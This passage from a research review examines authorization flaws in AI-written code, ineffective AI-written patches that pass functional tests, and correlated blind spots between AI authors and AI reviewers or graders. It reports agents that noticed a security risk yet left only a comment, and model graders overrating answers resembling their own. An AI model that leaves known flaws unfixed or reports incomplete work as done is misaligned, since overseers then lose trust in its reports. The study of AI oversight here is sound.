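The first figure is a poor measure of performance on authorization, because 37.5% of the answers were incorrectly formatted patches that the researchers could not apply. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 30.4% to 75.4% with both kinds of help, almost as high as the score of Claude Code running the same model. As in the detection experiment, access to the repository made a large difference.

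Most of the flaws date from around 2022, so the models may have seen the official fixes in training, but Liu and colleagues found almost no exact copies of those fixes among the patches they sampled.

### Repairs that look complete

Across all the systems, 2,735 patches could be applied and, where necessary, compiled. Of these, 810 failed at least one test:

| Result | Patches |
|---|---|
| The application works, but the attack still succeeds | 588 |
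| The attack fails, but legitimate use fails too | 169 |
| The attack succeeds and legitimate use fails | 53 |

Developers who ran only the functional tests would have accepted all 588 patches in the first row. Three of the examples that Liu and colleagues describe show how convincing an ineffective repair can look:

- Kimi K2.7-Code added a check that read a field called `disabled`. The application records the same information in a field called `active`, so the check had no effect. The file that defines the field was not among those the model received.
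- DeepSeek-V4 Pro required the correct permission for a medical report. Two groups of staff who should not have had that permission still held it, and the patch did not take it away.
- DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote a sensible ownership check in a new function, but the endpoint never called the function.

A reviewer who read only the edited lines could approve any of these patches. To reject them, the reviewer would need to look up the field's definition, each group's permissions and the code that handles the request, all of which are outside the edits.

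The researchers also used a model to classify the causes of the 810 failures, and three doctoral students confirmed 96% of its labels in a sample. Among the 588 patches that left the attack working, 81% made a wrong or incomplete decision about who should have access, and 46% missed part of the flaw, such as a second endpoint with the same problem. Letting the models request other files reduced the share of all patches that missed part of the flaw from 16.6% to 5.6%. The share with a wrong decision about access fell proportionally less, from 31.6% to 18.3%.

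Two other repair studies suggest that policy is particularly difficult. *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 230 published flaws of many kinds. In its method, before one agent writes any code, another defines which inputs the repair must block and which behaviour it must preserve. The average success rate was 79%, compared with about 70% for Codex, and the largest gains were on authorization flaws. The method made little difference on SQL injection, where the repair follows a familiar pattern.

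In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) examined 319 patches that a Gemini Flash model wrote for flaws in Java programs. Of the patches for permission flaws, 35% passed the functional tests but left the flaw exploitable, compared with 10.3% of all patches. But the 35% figure comes from only 20 patches, and the model made five attempts at each flaw, so it covers about four flaws.

A patch that passes an attack test may still be incomplete, because the test covers only the attacks its author thought of. In *P2Patch* (2026), a program searched for new ways to exploit 101 flaws in C, C++ and Java code after a patch had passed its tests, and it found one in 41% of runs.

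Patches written by people have similar defects. When Liu and colleagues ran their tests on the 46 official patches, five failed. Three left the published attack working and three blocked legitimate use; one patch did both. In the medical-records system, one official patch checked for a permission under the wrong name, and doctors could not write prescriptions until the developers corrected it two months later.

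Another official patch passed both tests but protected only some of the endpoints with the same flaw. Many of the models' patches also protected a neighbouring deletion endpoint that the models had not been instructed to check. That endpoint had had the same flaw for more than three years, and its developers fixed it in June 2026 after the researchers reported it.

These errors also affect how to read paired tests, because those tests assume that the developers' repaired version is sound. If some repairs in the 69 pairs were incomplete, some reports scored as false alarms were correct.

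## Tests and audits of AI-written code: does it concentrate authorization flaws?

The faulty repairs that Liu and colleagues tested show that models can write authorization flaws as well as miss them. Tests and audits of complete applications confirm this, finding such flaws in both small AI-written test programs and public websites. But the evidence does not show that AI-written code has more authorization flaws than human code would, or that they make up an unusually large share of its flaws.

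| Claim | What a study needs |
|---|---|
| AI-written code has authorization flaws | Confirmed flaws in code that a model is known to have written |
| It has more of them than human code | Human and AI versions of the same application, tested in the same way |
| They form a larger share of its flaws | Counts of every kind of flaw in both versions, with equally good detection of each kind |

### Number and share

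Suppose a team of people and three models each write the accounting application, and a perfect audit finds only authorization and injection flaws.

| Author | Authorization flaws | Injection flaws | Authorization share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Model A | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Model C | 20 | 60 | 25% |

Authorization flaws make up twice as large a share of Model A's flaws as of the human team's, but Model A wrote no more of them. Model B has the same high share as Model A, though it wrote half as many authorization flaws as the team. Model C wrote twice as many as the team, and its share is no higher than the team's. We therefore can't tell from the share how many authorization flaws an application has unless we also know its total number of flaws.

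The share of flaws that involve access control also depends on what the auditor counts. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) reports 75 confirmed findings in AI-written programs, of which 11 concern access control and 4 concern injection. Another 48 are configuration problems, some of which came from the container the researchers ran the programs in. Access control makes up 15% of all the findings, but 41% without the configuration problems.

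### Tests of newly written applications

For *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Khan (2026) had GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write 75 small backends (the server side of an application). Each model wrote five backends for each of five tasks: login, role-based access control, file uploads, payments, and webhooks (messages that one program sends another when something happens). Khan then examined the results in three ways.

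Two static analyzers mostly reported configuration problems. In the role-based task, more than three quarters of their confirmed findings were passwords and similar secrets written into the code. Khan then ran a scanner that sends unusual requests to each running backend. It reported no improper access control, but it never logged in on the role-based task, because only an administrator could create users there and the scanner had no administrator account.

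Manual testing gave very different results. Khan tested 30 backends by hand and confirmed flaws in 22, including some for which the automated tools had reported nothing. In several role-based backends, the sign-up endpoint let new users choose their own role, so anyone could register as an administrator. GPT-5.2 made this mistake in two of five attempts, and DeepSeek made it too. The request passed validation because the code's definition of a valid request included the role.

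The 30 backends were the three best and three worst for each task by an earlier vulnerability score, so 22 in 30 is not an estimate of the rate among all 75. The role-based task accounted for 14 of the 45 flaws that Khan confirmed by hand, more than any other task, but some of these, such as a backend running out of memory on very large requests, had nothing to do with authorization. Khan does not give a total for authorization flaws, and no human programmers did the same tasks.

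In March 2026, DryRun Security published a test of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent, given no security guidance, built a family allergy tracker and an online racing game through a series of pull requests. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, 26 of the 30 pull requests contained at least one flaw, and the scans reported 143 issues. Broken access control was the most widespread flaw, appearing in both applications from all three agents, mainly as sensitive operations that anyone could perform without logging in.

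The count of 143 comes from scans during development. The final scans of the six applications reported 53 issues. Some of these may have been in the allergy tracker's starting code, where an initial scan had found nine. Help Net Security gives no count for each kind of flaw, so "most widespread" does not mean most numerous. DryRun sells the AI reviewer used to produce these counts, and the test included no human programmers for comparison.

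*The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) used prompts that did state the access policy. Users could see only their own jobs, only a job's owner could share it, and only administrators could use the administration endpoints. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 built the application three times each in two web frameworks, FastAPI and Next.js. Ong and Vikati then ran 25 tests of the stated requirements, some of which sent requests from accounts that should have been refused.

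In FastAPI, Claude Code passed 96% of these tests and Codex 92%, with the same scores in every run. The FastAPI failures that Ong and Vikati describe involved page sizes and password storage, not access to other users' data. In Next.js, the averages were lower, between 73% and 75%, and the administrator checks worked in some runs but not in others, so stating the policy was not always enough. Static analyzers reported nothing in any of the 12 versions, including those that failed the tests.

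### Simple and complex permissions

The security company Xint expected AI-written applications to be full of injection and IDOR flaws. Its report, *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, describes 27 small applications written by five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They included link shorteners built from a careful specification and message boards built from little more than a request for "a simple board". Xint also scanned one large application, a content-management system that AI had rewritten from older code to make it more secure.

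In the small applications, models consistently added the ownership check in simple cases, such as preventing one user from editing another's post. In the large one, more complex rules failed. For example, a user who managed one board could also edit a board that someone else managed. The table groups the findings from Xint's chart.

| Kind of flaw | 27 small applications | One large application |
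|---|---|---|
| Authorization, including IDOR | 22 (11%) | 66 (28%) |
| Injection | 3 (2%) | 41 (17%) |
| Resource exhaustion | 71 (36%) | 22 (9%) |
| Everything else | 100 (51%) | 109 (46%) |
| Total | 196 | 238 |

Xint concludes that detailed authorization works in small applications and fails as they grow, which is plausible because larger applications have more endpoints and more exceptions to their rules. But injection flaws increased even faster. The small applications had about seven authorization flaws for every injection flaw, and the large one had fewer than two. Part of the rise in authorization's share also comes from a fall in resource exhaustion flaws, such as unlimited requests.

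The comparison has only one large application, and it was a rewrite that may have inherited old design decisions, while the small applications were new. Xint sells the scanner that produced the findings, had no human-written applications for comparison, and contradicts itself on whether it proved that all 434 flaws were exploitable. The most useful result is the low number of simple ownership flaws, because it goes against both Xint's expectation and its commercial interest.

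### Benchmarks of secure code generation

Several well-known benchmarks measure how often models write insecure code, but their headline figures are of little use for judging authorization. BaxBench has 392 tasks in which a model writes a complete backend. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) reports that about half of the programs that worked correctly were still exploitable, but that figure combines different kinds of flaw.

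In SusVibes, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, agents add features to existing Python projects. "Vibe coding" means describing software to a model and accepting the code with little or no review. The benchmark has 186 tasks, each built from a real security repair:

1. The researchers found a feature that a person had written with a flaw and that developers later fixed.
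2. They removed the feature from the project and had a model write a request for it that did not mention security.
3. An agent wrote the feature again.
4. One set of tests checked that it worked, and another checked for the original flaw.

SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent that most often produced working code, wrote a working feature in 57% of tasks. Only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure, so almost 80% of its working solutions were insecure.

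These results cannot show whether agents do worse than people. The researchers included a task only if a person had got it wrong, so the human failure rate is 100% by design. A fair comparison would need tasks chosen without knowing whether a person had got them right.

Zhao and colleagues report some results for access control, but on very few tasks. They compared Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in four kinds of project, such as data science and developer tools, counting only tasks that both had solved. Gemini's solutions were secure in 50% of the access-control tasks in one kind of project, which could mean one task out of two, and in none of them in two other kinds.

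Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* tests newer agents on an extended version with 200 tasks. In results through May 2026, Cursor with GPT-5.5 had the best security score. It wrote working code in 84.9% of tasks and code that was also secure in 24.0%, so about 72% of its working solutions were insecure. The benchmark covers 77 classes of weakness, but Endor Labs does not publish separate scores for them. Endor Labs promotes its own security product for coding agents on the same page.

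The security company Veracode reports an average pass rate of 56% over more than 100 models. For Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the company tested 11 new models on 80 tasks. Trent (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*, lists the results by kind of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Approximate pass rate |
|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
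| Cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Log injection, in which user input can forge log entries | 12% |

Authorization is not on this list, so the 56% average is not evidence about authorization flaws. The same applies to the roughly 55% figure in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). But the separate results show that AI-written code still has many pattern flaws. Cross-site scripting remains very common, though models usually avoid SQL injection.

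### Flaw counts from repositories

Other studies have compared AI-written and human-written code in real repositories. Many count alerts from static analyzers, which makes them nearly useless for assessing authorization flaws, as the tests by Duarte and colleagues showed.

The results also conflict. *SWE-chat* (2026) used Semgrep to count new flaws in each commit (a saved set of changes). Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written only by people. The flaws included path traversal, command injection and SQL injection. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) used CodeQL and found fewer alerts in AI code than in matched human code, 10.04 per 1,000 lines compared with 13.56. Many of those alerts concerned unused code, and the rates of high-risk alerts were similar.

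Two other studies that used Semgrep also found mostly pattern flaws. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), code from an OpenAI model had 13,419 cases of command injection, compared with 2,243 in human code, while code from a Qwen model was closer to the human profile. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 675 pull requests and most often found inefficient text-matching patterns that can make a program hang. These results don't show that authorization flaws are rare in AI-written code, because the tools had little chance of finding them.

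Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, avoided this problem by starting from more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs, the numbered public records of security flaws. They used a classifier to decide which files AI had written, then ranked types of weakness by how often AI code was involved. Input handling and encoding accounted for 62.7% of the weaknesses most closely tied to AI, and access control for only 9.6%. The researchers concluded that AI's flaws come mainly from unsafe coding patterns rather than mistakes about permissions.

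This is the most direct evidence here against the idea that AI-written code concentrates authorization flaws, but it depends on the study's classifier, which may be unreliable. The classifier's examples of human code all date from 2008 to 2010, while its examples of AI code came from recent models, so it may partly have learned to tell old code from new. By one of the study's measures, AI's contribution was 60% to 68% throughout 2022, which seems too high given that OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that November. The data also end in 2025 and include only flaws that somebody found and published.

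By contrast, Trent reports that Apiiro, another security company, found a 322% rise in privilege-escalation paths with AI-assisted development, along with fewer simple bugs. Such paths let users gain permissions they should not have. But Trent does not give a rate per line of code. A 322% rise means about four times as many paths, so if developers also produced about four times as much code, the rate would not have changed.

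### Deployed applications

The best evidence on applications in real use comes from *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, in which Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 open-source web applications running on the public internet. They identified AI-written code by the traces that Claude Code and the app-building service Lovable leave in projects. Claude Code, for instance, often names itself as an author of its commits. They included a project only if AI had made the first commit and these markers covered at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code.

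This produced 9,041 applications, of which 984 were web applications with a working public site. The researchers chose 200 of those at random and examined them in four steps:

1. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and GitHub Copilot with GPT-5.3-Codex each audited every application twice, with two different sets of security instructions. They produced 11,150 reports.
2. The researchers merged duplicates and kept only flaws that AI-written commits had introduced, which left 2,125.
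3. An agent traced each flaw through the code and tried a harmless test on the live site. This left 1,287.
4. Two of the researchers independently reviewed the rest and confirmed 1,186.

Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one confirmed flaw. The table shows the five largest categories of flaw. Its last two columns give the share of these applications affected and OWASP's figure for applications in general.

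| Category | Flaws | Share of flaws | Applications affected | OWASP's figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 28.6% | 64.0% | 3.74% | 17 |
| Injection | 199 | 16.8% | 54.0% | 3.08% | 18 |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 14.8% | 51.5% | 2.92% | 18 |
| Cryptographic failures | 112 | 9.4% | 36.5% | 3.80% | 10 |
| Security misconfiguration | 108 | 9.1% | 36.5% | 3.00% | 12 |

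Broken access control is the largest category, and Deng and colleagues rated 79% of its flaws high or critical, compared with 66% of all the flaws. Authorization flaws are therefore common in deployed AI-written applications, at least among open-source projects built with these two tools.

The study does not establish that AI is to blame for how common authorization flaws are. It includes no human-written applications, and Deng and colleagues warn against comparing its results directly with OWASP's data, which come largely from automated tests. The large ratios may reflect how thoroughly each group looked for flaws more than who wrote the code.

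Comparing the ratios with each other is a little more informative, and as a rough check it gives no support to the idea that AI-written code concentrates authorization flaws in particular. If AI-written code did this, the ratio for access control should be higher than those for injection and authentication, but it is about the same. Automated tests are also worse at finding authorization flaws than injection flaws, so OWASP's figure for access control is probably a bigger underestimate, and correcting it would lower the ratio.

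The shares also depend on which flaws the auditing agents could find. When two outside researchers audited 20 of the applications by hand, they found nothing that the agents had missed. The agents also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable practice application. But there is no separate result for authorization flaws, which could be harder for the agents to find than other kinds.

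Deng and colleagues also cite CVE-2025-48757, the official record of an authorization flaw in sites that Lovable generated. The sites' databases had inadequate row-level security, the database rules that decide which rows each user may read or change. In the accounting application, such a rule would return an invoice only to the account that owns it. Because the Lovable sites lacked adequate rules, people who had not logged in could get users' data. The record lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

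AI almost certainly wrote the code in this case, because the sites came from an AI service. The record covers sites that different people built with that service, so the flaw is more than one developer's oversight. But a single record is not enough to establish how many sites had the flaw or how often human developers make the same mistake.

### Fewer pattern flaws, or an unstated policy?

Access control could account for a high share of flaws because models have become better at avoiding pattern flaws, which would raise that share even if the number of authorization flaws stayed the same, as with Model A above. Some evidence supports this. Injection was rare in the small applications that Xint scanned, and models passed about 83% of Veracode's SQL injection tests.

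However, pattern flaws have not disappeared. Models passed only about 15% of the tests for cross-site scripting, and more than half of the applications that Deng and colleagues audited had an injection flaw. Even if all 199 injection flaws in their sample vanished, access control's share of the total would rise only from 28.6% to 34.3%. In Xint's small applications, which had almost no injection flaws, authorization flaws were still only 11% of the total because other kinds of flaw were more common.

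The other explanation is that users don't include the policy in their prompts. For example, a user may ask for an application that stores invoices without specifying whether employees may read all of them. Deng and colleagues attribute 658 of the 1,186 flaws in their study (55.5%) to "hidden security rules", requirements missing from the user's request. These flaws were most common in access control and injection.

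The 55.5% figure overstates the role of missing policies. Many of the hidden rules apply to every application, such as storing passwords in a protected form or removing executable code from user input. A user should not have to state those, and a model can follow them without knowing anything about the business. Only some of the 658 flaws depend on a decision that the user alone could make.

In other cases, to which Deng and colleagues attribute 110 flaws, the agent had the policy but applied it inconsistently. In one application, the agent added an access check to a new group of endpoints but left 11 older ones without it. In DryRun's test, all the agents also built login checks for the racing game's ordinary requests but didn't apply them to its live connections. A clearer prompt might not prevent such mistakes, but comparing the code with neighbouring code could reveal them.

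Deng and colleagues also tested whether different prompts or models would help. They took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. None of the prompts mentioned the flaw. The baseline was GPT-5.6-Terra with a short request, and each other condition changed one thing. The table shows how often the flaw came back in three runs per condition.

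| Condition | All 70 flaws | The 22 from hidden rules |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Prompt asks for code "ready for production" | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| Agent has extra security instructions | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Prompt has detailed technical instructions | 45.7% | 36.4% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna | 39.5% | 40.9% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.2% | 24.2% |

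Asking for production-ready code cut the flaws from hidden rules by three quarters, even though the request stated none of the rules. The model must therefore have been able to work out many of them but had not done so when given an ordinary request. Detailed technical instructions made the results worse. Deng and colleagues think the agents followed these instructions more literally and used less of their own judgment. The results don't separate authorization flaws from other flaws, though, and a model may be much better at working out that passwords need protection than at working out who may read an invoice.

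A general security instruction is also a poor substitute for a policy. Andročec had Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 build 100 applications each, with and without a paragraph of security requirements. One requirement was that users could act only on their own resources. When the paragraph was included, scanners reported about a third fewer problems, but most of the improvement was in areas such as browser security settings. Nobody confirmed the findings by hand, and the scanners could not show whether ownership checks had improved.

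The rule in that paragraph suits the accounting application, but it would hide invoices from the small firm's employees. The agents applied such requirements even where they made no sense. Twenty of the specifications for one language described applications with no users or accounts. With the paragraph, 36 of 38 applications built from these specifications included login or session software, compared with 17 without it.

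Telling an agent which class of weakness a task involves does not help much either. When Zhao and colleagues did this for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet on SusVibes, the share of working and secure solutions rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. Training may help more. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *SecureVibe* that agents that wrote working but insecure code were less than half as likely to have planned and tested effectively for the hidden risks. They trained a model on security planning and testing as well as coding, which improved its security results on SusVibes by 11.5 points.

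To test the second explanation directly, researchers would give agents and human programmers the same specification, once with every access rule stated and once without, and then try each endpoint from several accounts. None of these studies did that. Ong and Vikati came closest, but they stated the rules every time. Their FastAPI results show that agents can reliably enforce a simple policy they are given, but not how often the agents would have guessed the policy without being told.

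An agent may recognize a risk and still not address it. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, the agent had explicitly acknowledged the danger in 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw came back. It often left a warning or a comment instead of fixing the flaw.

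## Experiments on shared errors between AI authors and AI reviewers

A flaw that an AI author leaves in the code does harm only if the reviewer misses it too. How often that happens depends on how many flaws each of them misses and on whether they tend to miss the same ones. None of the experiments below measures how often an AI reviewer misses authorization flaws that an AI author wrote. The closest evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, planted errors and a comparison of five AI reviewers on one application.

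### How correlation changes what a review catches

Suppose the author and the reviewer each miss a share m of the possible flaws. For the author, missing a flaw means writing it and leaving it in the code. If their misses have correlation r, the share of flaws that both miss is

m² + r·m(1 − m)

This is the standard definition of correlation for two yes-or-no outcomes, rearranged. When r is 0, knowing that the author missed a flaw doesn't help predict whether the reviewer will miss it. When r is 1, the author and reviewer miss exactly the same flaws. The table uses m = 0.4.

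| Correlation r | Flaws that both miss | Share of the author's flaws that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |

In all three cases, the reviewer's recall over all possible flaws is 60%. A team that relied on that figure would expect the reviewer to catch 60% of the author's flaws, which is right only if r is 0.

If the author misses a share a and the reviewer a different share b, they both miss ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

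Correlation between models' errors matters less when each model misses most flaws anyway. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), recall on 144 real IDORs ranged from 6.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 38.2% for Claude Opus 5. Even if their misses were independent, two reviewers with 20% recall would both miss 64% of the flaws, compared with 80% if their misses were identical.

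### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The worry about shared errors is older than language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. In theory, this is very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and could not discuss the task with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs.

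Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing removes one-off mistakes more easily than common misconceptions. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. All the shared faults they analysed involved programs from both universities, so separate teaching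 had not prevented them.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI authors. Combinations of five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

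Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. These programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle is sometimes enough. Ron and colleagues measured the correlation between each pair of programs that had failed at least once. Pairs from different coding agents failed on exactly the same inputs only a little less often (87 of 158, or 55%) than pairs from the same agent (34 of 52, or 65%).

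Majority voting still reduced failures. Across every possible group of three programs, the average fell from 387 to 131. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their three programs were wrong on each one.

Both experiments used one small mathematical problem and compared authors with each other. A reviewer has a different task, because it reads finished code and can look for errors it might have made itself.

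### Wrong answers that models share

The largest studies of shared errors use multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

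Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

These percentages cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they don't measure how often that happens and are not values of r. Random choice is also a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Still, an error that a reviewer shares with the author can directly mislead its review. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself, so it overrated models less accurate than itself.

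Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether errors become more alike as models improve. Accurate models agree a lot simply because they are often right, so the researchers removed that effect:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. A κ of 0 means that the models agree as often as expected, and a positive κ means that they agree more often. The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. κ was higher among more accurate models.

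Goel and colleagues also found that models used as graders gave higher scores to answers from models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

Shared misses can fall even as errors become more similar. If m is 0.4 and r is 0.3, the author and the reviewer miss the same 23% of flaws. If better models halve m to 0.2 while r doubles to 0.6, that figure falls to 14%, although shared misses would make up a larger proportion of the remaining errors.

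Most of this evidence also comes from tasks unlike code review. Apart from a test by Kim and colleagues on rating job applicants, both studies rely on multiple-choice questions, which Goel and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A coding agent can open another file or run a test before it decides, and nobody has shown that its errors follow the same pattern.

### Reviews by the same model and by another

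*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to code review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short works in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it planted five errors in each work, 150 in total. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed the works in 900 sessions under ten conditions.

The main comparison gave every reviewer only the finished work, without the request that had produced it.

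| Two reviews | Planted errors found by at least one |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, in new sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair was clearly better than two Claude reviews but not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 145 errors where Song could compare them, the mixed pair found 82 and GPT-5.4 alone found 76. The gain over two Claude reviews may therefore come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Adding a Gemini 2.5 Pro review raised the total only to 58%.

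Song's counts also allow an estimate of r. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. Independent reviewers with those miss rates would both have missed about 54 of the errors, but the two models both missed 65, which corresponds to an r of about 0.3. Models from different companies thus shared some blind spots, but not all.

The results for code alone do not suggest that a model reviews its own work poorly. In a new session, Claude had an F1 of 40.7% on the Python code. GPT-5.4 had 29.8% with the same instructions and 37.2% when it also saw the original request. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored much higher than Claude. Each figure is based on only ten works.

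Reviewing in a new session made little difference. Across all 30 works, Claude's F1 was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the conversation where it had written the work, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Asking for a second review in the same conversation lowered F1 to 21.7%.

The experiment has several weaknesses. The table uses Claude's best run, which found 56 errors, while its other two runs found 37 and 29. A program matched the reviewers' reports to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, although many of Claude's reviews were in English. Song could not check Claude's results against its original output.

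The model planted these errors on purpose rather than making them unknowingly. Song's estimate of r therefore describes two reviewers, and r might be different for an author and a reviewer.

### Models that review their own flaws

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) used flaws that models had written unintentionally. Five models wrote short C and Python programs from 50 requests. For 90 of the programs, a mathematical solver found an input that triggered a flaw. The researchers then returned 89 of these to the models that had written them and asked for a security review.

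The models recognized 70 of the 89 as vulnerable, or 79%. GPT-4o did worst, recognizing 12 of its own 18, while Mistral Large recognized all 17 of its own. The other three models were Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all five are now old.

The result is strong evidence against the simplest form of the worry, that a model cannot see a flaw it wrote. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models had the knowledge but did not apply it while writing. They may apply it when a request mentions security and shows them one short program. By contrast, when Deng and colleagues asked an agent to review its own changes as part of building a feature, flaws appeared almost as often as without the request.

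The experiment cannot show whether models are worse at finding flaws in their own code than in code by other authors. They missed 21% of their own flaws, but the researchers did not measure how many similar flaws they miss when others wrote the code. The researchers also included no sound programs in the self-review, so they could not measure false alarms.

None of the five groups of requests concerned authorization. The one labeled "AUTH" covers password hashing, login tokens and sessions. Many of the proven flaws were calculations that produce a number too large for the computer to store, which a reviewer can recognize without knowing who is allowed to use the program.

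### Why different finds do not prove independent misses

A test by the security company Echo seems to show that AI models miss very different flaws. Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 searched the same three open-source projects with the same surrounding software. According to *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026), Echo reduced their 446 reports to 121 distinct issues. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

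Those counts are almost exactly what independent reviewers would produce. If the projects contained 287 issues and each model found a random sixth of them, about 100 issues would appear in only one model's results, 20 in two models' results, and 1 in all three. But three runs of a single model would give the same counts if each run found a random sixth. The experiments by Tal and colleagues showed that repeated runs of one model often differ. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, reports that a single run of its bug-hunting agent finds only about half of the bugs that several runs would. To show that the choice of model matters, Echo would have to compare its three models with three runs of each. Mitchell mentions no such comparison.

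The 121 issues also include only those that somebody found. In the example with 287 issues, all three models miss 166. If the code had 300 more issues that no model could recognize, the counts of 100, 20 and 1 would stay the same, but the number of shared misses would rise from 166 to 466. A study can measure shared misses only if it has a list of flaws that does not depend on the reviewers.

Song's experiment, which has both the repeated runs and the independent list, shows that two reviewers can share less than half of their finds and still overlap more than chance would predict. Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 41% of their combined finds, while independent reviewers that found as many errors would have shared about 25%. Averaged over all the runs, two sessions with the same model shared 52% to 62%, while Claude shared 37% to 46% with the other models that Song compared. A different model therefore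 found somewhat different errors, though differences in how many errors each reviewer found could explain part of that gap.

Some differences between models persist when the test is repeated. In Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a known bug in the OpenBSD operating system in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 did so in none.

### Shared misses on authorization flaws

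The best evidence on authorization compares reviewers with each other. In Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), five models each searched for IDORs five times in a repository with 27 confirmed ones. The table counts a flaw as found if the model reported it in at least one run.

| Model | IDORs found |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 | 7 of 27 |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 of 27 |
| MiniMax M3 | 5 of 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 27 |
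| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 27 |
| At least one of the five | 8 of 27 |

All five models missed the same 19 flaws. If their misses had been independent, they would all have missed only about 9. Kimi K2.7 found seven flaws, and the other four models together found only one that it had missed.

Four of the flaws were found by every model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found only four each, so both must have found those four and missed the same 23. Their r on this repository was 1, although different companies built them.

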